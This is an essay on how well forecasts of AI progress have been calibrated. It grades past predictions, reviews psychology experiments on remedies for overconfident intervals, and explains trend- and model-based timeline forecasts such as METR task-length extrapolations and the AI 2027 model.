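In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, chose ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She scored the forecasts in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, and probably made a simple visual novel game. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

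Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Still, it had done about four of the five tasks expected by December, with more than a third of the year left. Her error was small because she had left enough room in her forecasts for faster progress.

### The surprise in mathematics

The largest error in the record is about mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with the company's internal Claude models. The proof came less than two years into an expected wait of about 30. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among problems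 recently resolved with substantial help from AI, along with the Navier–Stokes problems, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

Other forecasters missed by less. The expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the panel gave a 20% chance by 2030. Todd's 7% by the end of 2027 is closer to the panel's forecast than it looks, because it covers only about half as long a period. Even so, Todd's forecast put a proof in 2026 near the lower end of a 90% interval.

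Seventeen forecasters gave a more useful distribution on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their median was December 2035, about nine years later than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they put a 26.5% chance on a date before 2030. A 90% interval would therefore have started before 2030 and could well have included 2026. The Riemann proof may not settle their question, which also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

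A few people did expect this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who forecast such progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

### The 2016 survey and its repeat

The best evidence that experts can forecast AI well comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander checked their forecasts. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were already overdue. AI had begun to write good high school history essays in 2023, the median year. Only one milestone fell outside what Alexander calls the researchers' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

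The survey's record is less impressive than it looks, because an interval for a date can't miss on the late side until its upper end has passed. The survey asked for the years by which each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened, which form an 80% interval. If a researcher had given 2018 to 2040 for a milestone that AI still had not reached in 2023, that interval could not yet have missed. Progress in mathematics has since made the record worse. In 2016 the median date for proving theorems fit for a top journal was 2066, and only an extremely wide interval around that date could have included the 2020s.

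AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. By the time Alexander checked, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median date and eight before the lower end of the interval. AI had already reached three of them when the survey went out, including beating top poker players, which it did in 2019 and the researchers expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

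Checking so soon exaggerates the failure, because any milestone that AI reaches within months of a survey will look early, and milestones that come later than forecast can't be counted yet. But if the intervals were calibrated, AI should reach only about three of the 32 milestones before the lower end of their intervals, however long one waits, and it had already reached eight.

Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, no matter when they are asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, although people who had learned nothing new should have kept the same date. Someone who always predicts that AI will write essays in six or seven years would look right if asked in 2016 but badly wrong if asked in 2022. The first survey's good result may therefore be due more to its timing than to the researchers'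 knowledge.

### Forecasts of fast change

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd found none by October 2026. This is only modest evidence of skill, because national economies seldom change much in a year or two. But it shows that people haven't underestimated everything about AI. Respondents to the 2025 survey, who followed AI closely, also expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

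Company leaders have tended to predict AI progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success and four failures among the five predictions it had settled by September. The failures include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, so it is bound to overrepresent bold ones. The leaders' most important forecasts are of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates have not yet passed.

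*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change the scenario expected in two years would take about three. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario predicted a top SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

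Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the scenario's forecasts. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. So even people who expected AI to improve faster than it did could underestimate how much customers would pay for it.

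### Which fault the record displays

On benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, most of the forecasts that missed by a lot were too low. Intervals that were only too narrow would have missed in both directions, so this indicates that the forecasts were also centered too low. The forecasts are not independent, since many people failed to foresee the same few advances. But the pattern appeared in 2022 and was still there in 2026, with different forecasters and benchmarks, so one unlucky year can't explain it.

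The central estimates in Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts and the 2025 survey, however, were close to the results on most benchmarks, and company leaders predicted faster progress than occurred. Shifting every forecast toward faster progress would have improved the superforecasters' accuracy, but it would have worsened the company leaders' forecasts and the 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified.

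It is also hard to tell whether an interval was too narrow or centered on the wrong value when the forecaster didn't know which of two trends would continue, as Todd didn't in early 2025. If the forecaster gives a narrow interval around the midpoint between the two trends and misses, the center looks wrong, but the underlying mistake was making the interval too narrow to include both trends.

But widening a bad estimate equally on both sides is a poor solution. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, and the odds of solving a problem (problems solved for each one failed) ended up about 33 times as high as that implied. An interval that allowed for an error of that size in either direction would run from about 1% to 94%. Scores below 24% were already ruled out, because the best score had reached 24% by the start of 2025 and a record can't fall. The uncertainty was above the estimate,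 so Todd needed a wider range on that side.

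## Ways of asking and training that are meant to widen intervals

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress need better information about AI, but those whose ranges are too narrow may only need to be asked differently or to practice with feedback. Psychologists have tested both approaches, with mixed results, and one of the most promising remedies looks less effective after a more careful test.

### Asking for the two ends separately

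The simplest change is to ask for each end of the interval separately. In Soll and Klayman's experiment, this raised the share of 80% intervals that contained the true answer from 39% to 57%. The method was less successful in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), where 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. Each person gave an ordinary 90% interval and also named the two ends separately. The separate ends were 33°F apart on average, compared with 24°F for the ordinary intervals, yet both contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. Much of the extra width came from eight very wide ranges, so the method may have made a few people much vaguer without helping the rest.

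Several procedures for consulting experts also ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that people don't anchor on the guess. In three experiments reported in *Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy*, some participants gave their best guess first and others gave it last, after setting a range and stating how confident they were in it. The order didn't affect the calibration of their ranges, and it affected the accuracy of their best guesses in only one of nine tests.

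### Judging a range instead of producing one

People are much less overconfident when they judge a range that someone else has produced than when they produce their own. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, asked 20 students for 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Another 20 students saw those intervals and estimated the chance that each contained the true figure. Their estimates were only about 10 percentage points too high on average, so they were much less overconfident than the first group. Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that judging intervals instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence in two experiments.

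Haran and colleagues describe a method Winman and colleagues used to reach a 90% interval through a series of judgments about ranges the forecaster is given. The forecaster sees a range and states the chance that it contains the answer. If the chance is above 90%, the next range is narrower, and if it is below, the next range is wider. Someone forecasting a benchmark score might give 60% to a range of 40 to 60, 80% to a range of 30 to 70, and 90% to a range of 20 to 80, which becomes their interval. Intervals made this way were less overprecise than those people produced directly.

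The benefit disappears once people go back to producing intervals. When Hansson and colleagues asked their judges to produce their own intervals, the judges were about as overconfident as the students who had produced intervals from the start. A forecaster therefore has to use the method every time to keep the benefit.

AI Impacts tried something similar with AI forecasts when it asked some researchers to name years and others to judge how likely a milestone was to arrive within fixed periods. The second group gave a late arrival much more probability, but nobody knows yet which answers were better. Starting from several different ranges might reduce anchoring on the first one.

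### Listing reasons for being wrong

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they mostly consider evidence for the answer they already favor. They gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering ten more, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength.

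On the ordinary questions, the volunteers' average confidence was 72% but 63% of their answers were right, a gap of about nine percentage points. Listing reasons reduced the gap to about three points. Confidence fell by two points and accuracy rose by four, although that rise could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons:

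| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Calibration improved significantly only when people wrote a reason against their chosen answer, and even then the drop in overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance. People also found it hard to write reasons against their answers. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 people from that group because they wrote mostly reasons in favor. Among people who wrote one reason for and one against, the reason against often only qualified the reason for.

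*Known Unknowns* (2015) counts this method among the successful remedies for overconfidence, along with appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue for the alternative. But Koriat and colleagues tested it on questions with two possible answers. For an interval, a forecaster would write down why the result might fall above the upper end and why it might fall below the lower one. Moore argues that people are overprecise because they overlook ways of being wrong. If so, this should help, but the 1980 experiments don't show that it does.

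### Putting a probability on every outcome

Haran and colleagues designed a method to make people consider values they would otherwise ignore. A form divides all the possible outcomes into ranges, such as 40–49°F and 50–59°F, and the forecaster gives each range a probability so that the total is 100%. A program then builds a 90% interval by starting with the most likely range and adding neighboring ranges, or part of one, until their combined probability reaches 90%.

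They compared these intervals with ordinary ones in three experiments:

| What people estimated | Hit rate of ordinary 90% intervals | Hit rate of intervals from boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The boxes did not improve the midpoints of people's intervals. In the experiment on presidents, they raised the hit rate by doubling the average width, from 18 years to 36. The interval score gives a penalty of one point for each year of width and 20 points for each year by which an interval misses, so the 18 extra years are worthwhile if they reduce the average miss by more than 0.9 years per question. That would happen if the answers that the boxes newly captured had been missed by about four years or more, which seems likely for people guessing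 dates across a century.

The experiment on presidents also suggested that the boxes had a lasting effect. People who had already filled in boxes for eight presidents gave ordinary intervals averaging 21 years for the next eight, while people who started with ordinary intervals averaged 16 years. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the boxes had changed how people thought, unlike methods that stop working when the format changes.

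### Hu and Simmons's ten tests

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, pointed out a problem with this evidence. Haran and colleagues had calculated one set of intervals from the boxes but asked people for the other set directly. People who see a row of boxes may feel they ought to assign some probability to most of them, even those containing values they consider impossible. This would widen the calculated intervals even if people were no less confident.

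Assigning even small probabilities to unlikely outcomes can make the calculated interval much wider. Suppose a benchmark's scale is divided into ten boxes of ten points each, and someone is certain that the score will be between 60% and 80%, with each half of that range equally likely. Their narrowest 90% interval is 18 points wide. If they instead put 2% in each of the other eight boxes and split the remaining 84% equally between the original two, it becomes 50 points wide.

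Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In ten preregistered studies (meaning that they had publicly committed to their methods beforehand), people predicted the results of upcoming sports games or the preferences of other participants. Some filled in boxes and others did not. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess and, in most studies, estimated the chance that it was within a few points of the truth. Nine of the studies had a comparison group that gave only a best guess:

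| Study | Questions | Change in stated chance of being right after filling in boxes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football scores | +4.3 points | Yes |
| 3 | Preferences | +4.2 (guess first), +4.6 (boxes first) | Yes |
| 4 | Preferences | −1.0 | No |
| 5 | Preferences | +4.0 | Yes |
| 6 | Football scores | +1.7 | No |
| 7 | Preferences | +2.8 | No |
| 8 | Preferences | +2.3 | No |
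| 9 | Basketball scores | +5.4 | Yes |
| 10 | Basketball scores | +5.2 | Yes |

Filling in the boxes usually made people slightly more confident, although Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. The participants were already overconfident. In the second study, they gave their guesses an average 60.5% chance of being within five points of the team's score, but only 37.7% were.

The last two studies also provided evidence for the suspected artifact. Some participants marked every range they thought was possible before they assigned probabilities, and more than 60% of them then put some probability on ranges they had not marked. Marking the possible ranges did not change people's confidence in these studies, so the increase in confidence seems to come from assigning the probabilities. Most people gave more than half of the total probability to the three ranges nearest their guess, and seeing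 this may have convinced them that their guess was right.

Hu and Simmons tried other ways of making people think about alternatives. Asking for a second-best and third-best guess made people more confident in their first guess. Asking how surprised they would be by each range had no clear effect. Hu and Simmons suggest that a remedy may have to convince people that other outcomes are more likely than they thought, since just considering those outcomes isn't enough. Writing down reasons why a forecast could be wrong might do that.

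These results undermine the claim that filling in boxes makes people less sure of themselves. They also cast doubt on the lasting effect, which Hu and Simmons did not find in a separate study. But they don't undermine the hit rates, and in most of the studies that allowed the comparison, Hu and Simmons again found that intervals calculated from boxes were wider than ordinary ones. The extra width can help someone who needs an interval that contains the answer, even if it comes partly from people filling in boxes out of politeness.

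However, when the form itself affects the width of an interval, that width is a poor guide to what the forecaster knows. In the experiment on Washington temperatures, Haran and colleagues gave some people ten main boxes and others twenty. People with twenty boxes used more of them, but not enough to offset the boxes' smaller size, so their intervals were narrower. A forecaster's uncertainty about the weather shouldn't depend on how the form is divided. People also still put too much probability near their best guess, so a 50% interval calculated from the boxes could be too narrow even when the 90% interval is about right.

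Hu and Simmons avoided using interval width to measure confidence because it barely predicted whether people would bet on their own forecasts. That is a good reason for psychologists to use other measures, but readers of AI forecasts care more about whether the intervals contain the results. The participants were members of the public, and Hu and Simmons leave open whether experts would respond the same way.

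### Training with feedback

Training might help with every later forecast, whatever the form of the question, but in another 1980 study the improvement did not extend to questions of the same form about different subjects. As Koriat and colleagues describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions and showed them after each session how well their stated probabilities matched their results. On questions about as hard as those in the experiments on reasons, training reduced 12 participants' overconfidence from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, so people had probably learned a simple adjustment, such as giving 80% when they felt like giving 90%.

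According to a review of earlier research in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), people don't become better calibrated by learning the right answer after each question or by receiving a score from a proper scoring rule. A summary of many answers is more useful, but a trainer often needs 100 or more answers to measure how miscalibrated someone is. Forecasters therefore need to see the overall pattern of their errors, in addition to having their predictions scored as Muehlhauser advises.

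Feedback can also help with intervals. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) describes an experiment in which people forecast how a series of numbers would continue. They were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, without making every interval extremely wide. They seem to have learned how much random variation the series had, which a forecaster also needs to know about a benchmark trend.

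The largest test of training came from the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, its research agency, IARPA, funded five university groups to compete at forecasting world events (*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The groups answered hundreds of questions, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the best Brier score won. One group, the Good Judgment Project, collected forecasts from volunteers around the world, trained some of them in probability and put some into teams.

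Moore, Swift and colleagues studied the project's calibration in 2017. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that they found its members exceptionally well calibrated and presented evidence that training and teamwork had helped. They also credited the incentives and how participants were selected, so training can't explain the whole result.

Good calibration on world politics has not carried over well to AI. Superforecasters, a group first identified by the Good Judgment Project, greatly underestimated progress on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. This fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that training on one subject may not help with another.

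### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* also reports an experiment in which people learned from an AI's stated probabilities. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. Then they practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally they judged 120 images without help.

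One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were much more cautious than its accuracy justified because the researchers had trained it on human judgments. A second group saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Only the first group became better calibrated. The typical gap between that group's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

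An AI that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain on most images to be well calibrated. Novices who were right only about 70% of the time had no reason to be so certain, and they already gave too many extreme answers. The cautious AI's confidence levels were therefore better for them to imitate, even though they were lower than its accuracy justified. The lack of a clear advantage in accuracy suggests that people mostly learned to be less extreme in general, not to recognize which images were hard.

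AI forecasters could try something similar, but the experiment used yes-or-no judgments about one kind of image. A general habit of caution would also widen every interval, including those already wide enough.

### Widening by a fixed factor

Forecasters can also assume that their first range will be too narrow and widen it. Alpert and Raiffa found that only about a third of true values fell inside people's 50% intervals. If errors follow a bell curve, making those intervals about 1.6 times as wide would raise that share to half. For 90% intervals that contain the truth only half the time, the factor is about 2.4.

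For quantities such as revenue, the correction works better on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, because otherwise the lower end of the interval can fall below zero. If a forecaster's first 90% interval for a company's revenue is $100 billion to $200 billion, widening it by a factor of 2.4 on that scale gives about $62 billion to $325 billion.

Widening an interval by a factor only works if the forecaster starts with the range that comes naturally. Someone who has read about overprecision may already have widened it, and would then correct the same error twice. The right factor also varies. Alpert and Raiffa noted large differences between people and between questions, and Budescu and Du found in 2007 that people's 50% intervals were too wide, their 70% intervals about right and their 90% intervals too narrow. A factor based on the forecaster's own record is therefore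 safer than one from the literature.

### A procedure for AI forecasts

None of these experiments used questions about AI progress, and there appears to be no controlled test of any of the remedies on such questions. Organizers of a forecasting survey could run one cheaply by assigning people at random to different forms of the same benchmark questions and comparing their interval scores a year later. Until someone does, an AI forecaster could reasonably follow these steps:

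1. Write down the lower and upper ends as answers to separate questions. The evidence for this is mixed, but it takes almost no time.
2. Write the best reason why the result could land above the upper end, then the best reason why it could land below the lower one, and move the ends if either reason is convincing. This helped with two-answer trivia questions, but for intervals it is only plausible.
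3. Ask how likely the range is to contain the result, and adjust it until the answer is 90%. Judging ranges has some of the best experimental support of any remedy here, at least for general knowledge. It is probably better if a colleague proposes the ranges.
4. For a quantity with natural limits, such as a benchmark score, spread 100% over a full set of boxes and compare the resulting interval with the one from step 3. Boxes raised hit rates in experiments, but any extra confidence they produce is not evidence that the forecast is right.
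5. Keep a record, and review the hit rate after every 50 to 100 results instead of reacting to each one. Experiments support this kind of feedback, but the benefit may not extend beyond the kind of question practiced.
6. Correct later intervals using that record. If 90% intervals have contained the result 70% of the time, with misses on both sides, make the next ones about 1.6 times as wide. If nearly all the misses were on one side, move the intervals in that direction first. This step rests on arithmetic, not on an experiment, and it assumes that the next year of AI progress will be about as hard to predict as the last.

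## Building an interval from trends, past cases and models

Forecasters can calculate a range from how similar cases turned out, from a trend, or from separate estimates of the parts of a question, instead of guessing a range and then correcting it. The calculation still rests on judgments, such as which cases count as similar, and an interval that leaves out doubt about those judgments will be too narrow.

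### Past cases

The outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. A 90% interval that runs from the smallest past gain to the largest requires 19 gains, and few AI benchmarks last long enough to supply that many yearly ones. But a forecaster can instead use the first-year gains on 19 different benchmarks, as long as the new benchmark isn't unusual.

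Human-level AI has never been built, so it has no such list of past cases. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tries to forecast its arrival without one. According to Epoch AI, the method treats each calendar year as one attempt at building AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Each year without AGI is slight evidence that this chance is low, just as each failed roll of a die with an unknown number of sides is slight evidence that the die has many sides.

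Davidson started the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, so by 2021 there had been 65 failures. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in m, then after n failures the simplest version of the method gives this chance of success within the next k years:

chance = k / (k + n + m − 1)

The formula also gives an interval for the wait, which depends heavily on m:

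| Chance in the first year | Chance within 15 years of 2021 | Median wait from 2021 | 90% interval for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 19% | 66 years | 3 to 1,250 years |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 164 years | 9 to 3,100 years |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 364 years | 19 to 6,900 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,064 years | 56 to 20,200 years |

Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research done or the computing power used. Both were growing quickly, so a year in the 2020s counted as many more attempts than a year in the 1960s, which made an early arrival more likely. Davidson settled on about an 8% chance of arrival by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

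A count of failures provides little information, so the intervals in the table are too wide to plan with. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted with other evidence. The yearly count alone would not have reflected the progress between 2021 and 2025, when AI went from failing most competition mathematics problems to reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The method would have recorded only four more failures and, with a starting chance of 1 in 300, lowered the yearly chance from 1 in 365 to 1 in 369.

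The starting chance has to come from past cases, and people disagree about which ones resemble AI. Davidson considered technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Cases vary widely even within one of these classes. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, recounts that in the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert expected everyone in his audience to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert thought only some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none would see the answer to a question about powers of √2. Mathematicians answered the question about √2 within a few years and proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open in 2013.

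The economist Robin Hanson used a different class, comparing advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which made the world economy grow far faster. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for cases that are much alike, such as student theses, but not for something that differs from every earlier case as much as AI does. No rule settles such disputes, but a forecaster can run the calculation with several classes and treat the differences between the results as part of the uncertainty.

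### Trends

Computer chess shows how much a good trend can add to expert guesses. In the 1989 poll of 43 computer chess experts, 13 expected a program to beat the world champion between 1992 and 1995, and 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, including 11 who said 2010 or later. An interval based on the spread of these guesses would have included the right year, 1997, but it would have been about two decades wide or wider. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in computer chess in 1990 and was almost exactly right.

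Chess was unusually easy to forecast because ratings put programs and people on the same scale. Suppose the best program is rated 2,500, the champion 2,800, and programs gain 30 to 50 points a year. Programs would catch up in six to ten years. The champion's rating serves as the threshold, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

Muehlhauser wanted a similar measure for AI as a whole. It would have to improve steadily enough to extrapolate, and some level of it would have to imply that human-level AI had arrived. METR's measurements of task length have become the most popular candidate, and they partly meet the first requirement. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If some ability requires tasks 100 times as long as today's, or 6.6 doublings, it would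 take 3.8 years to reach at the historical pace and 2.5 years at the 2025 pace.

METR publishes wide error bars with its measurements. In December 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Even so, this uncertainty shifts the forecast date of a later ability by less than a year if task length doubles every five months. The lower end of the interval is 1.4 doublings below the estimate, which would make the date seven months later, and the upper end is 2.1 doublings above it, which would make the date ten months earlier.

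Error bars also leave out uncertainty about the method that produced them. In November 2026, METR used an index that combines many tests to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate implies hardly any acceleration, which would seem very unlikely from the original interval alone.

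Task length does worse on Muehlhauser's other requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what task length would mean that AI could do all of a company's coding, or whether any finite length would. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore still disagree by years about when AI will reach that goal.

### Breaking a question into parts

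A forecaster who doesn't know how far away the goal is can give one range for the distance and another for the speed. Suppose the forecaster is 90% confident that an ability needs between 4 and 12 more doublings of task length, and 90% confident that each doubling will take between 3 and 8 months.

Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 12 to 96 months. That is too wide if the two quantities are independent, because it is unlikely that both will be extreme in the same direction. The usual solution is to treat each quantity as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The medians are then 6.9 doublings and 4.9 months, which multiply to 34 months. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 0.33 and 0.30, and they combine like the sides of a right triangle:

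√(0.33² + 0.30²) = 0.45

This gives a 90% interval of 16 to 71 months. The range of 12 to 96 would be right only if the two quantities rose and fell together, for example because whatever makes the goal more distant also slows progress toward it. Estimating the two separately and ignoring such a link causes errors here, as it does in the multiple-stage fallacy.

So far the forecaster has assumed that progress will consist of steady doublings that lead to the ability. Perhaps it won't. Training data might run short, or long software tasks might turn out to have little to do with the ability. Suppose the forecaster's alternative is a slower model with a median of 180 months and a log standard deviation of 0.7. The more weight this model gets, the higher the upper end of the interval:

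| Weight on the slower model | Lower end | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 months | 34 months | 71 months |
| 5% | 16 months | 35 months | 97 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 36 months | 180 months |
| 20% | 17 months | 39 months | 289 months |

A 20% weight makes the interval about five times as wide while moving the median by only five months. Doubt about the model can matter more than doubt about its inputs. Even if better measurements halved both of the original log standard deviations, the upper end would still be 289 months, because it now depends on the slower model alone.

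An alternative scenario can also widen the interval at the lower end. If the alternative is that AI speeds up its own development, with a median wait of 10 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, giving it a 20% weight moves the lower end from 16 months to about 8 and leaves the upper end near 67.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

The model behind *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), combined parts in this way to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that could do any coding job at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. One version of the model extended METR's trend to the task length such an AI would need to handle. The other estimated when AI would master a set of machine learning research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real engineering. Both allowed for AI speeding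 up research along the way. A computer ran the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, and the results formed a distribution of dates.

In June 2025, titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique. Much of it was about the shape of the curve. In many of the simulated futures, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, and an infinite number of doublings fit into 50 months. Such a curve hardly depends on where AI starts:

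| Doublings needed | Constant 5 months each | Each 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

Ten extra doublings put AI about a thousand times further from the goal at the start but add only 11 months. titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave good reason to choose this curve, and that other curves fitted the few measurements about as well but gave quite different dates. titotal also questioned the inputs for how much AI was already speeding up research, which implied slower past progress than METR had measured.

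Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the model's write-up, but disagreed with titotal about method. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called the specific criticisms excellent but thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. Nobody could meet those standards with so little data, so the interval should be wider and include the dates that other reasonable curves produce.

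Lifland had done something like this informally. The model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for factors the model might have left out. The scenario was set earlier than both dates because 2027 was the single most likely year. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely date comes before its median. In the doublings example, the most likely wait is about 28 months and the median is 34. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for fast progress.

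*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that independent institutions test influential models like this one, since hardly any AGI forecasts have resolved and their calibration is unknown. A blogger carried out the most thorough early test of this model.

### Revisions up to August 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In models of this kind, a later median usually means a wider interval, because the errors grow in proportion to the wait. If the median in the doublings example rose from 34 months to 68, the width would rise from 55 months to 109. The AI Futures Project similarly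 told a reader that new data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but data that pushed the dates later might increase it.

In April 2026, by contrast, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had cut its estimate of METR's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In a simple model of doublings, that change shortens the median wait and narrows the interval, each by about 23%.

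The August revision barely changed the medians but made the authors somewhat more confident. They had added two methods, which extrapolated AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

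All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which was one reason for the added confidence. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. If his expectations influenced the inputs to each method, the similar results are weaker evidence for those dates.

The three authors' August forecasts for the automated coder differed much more in width than in when they began:

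| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

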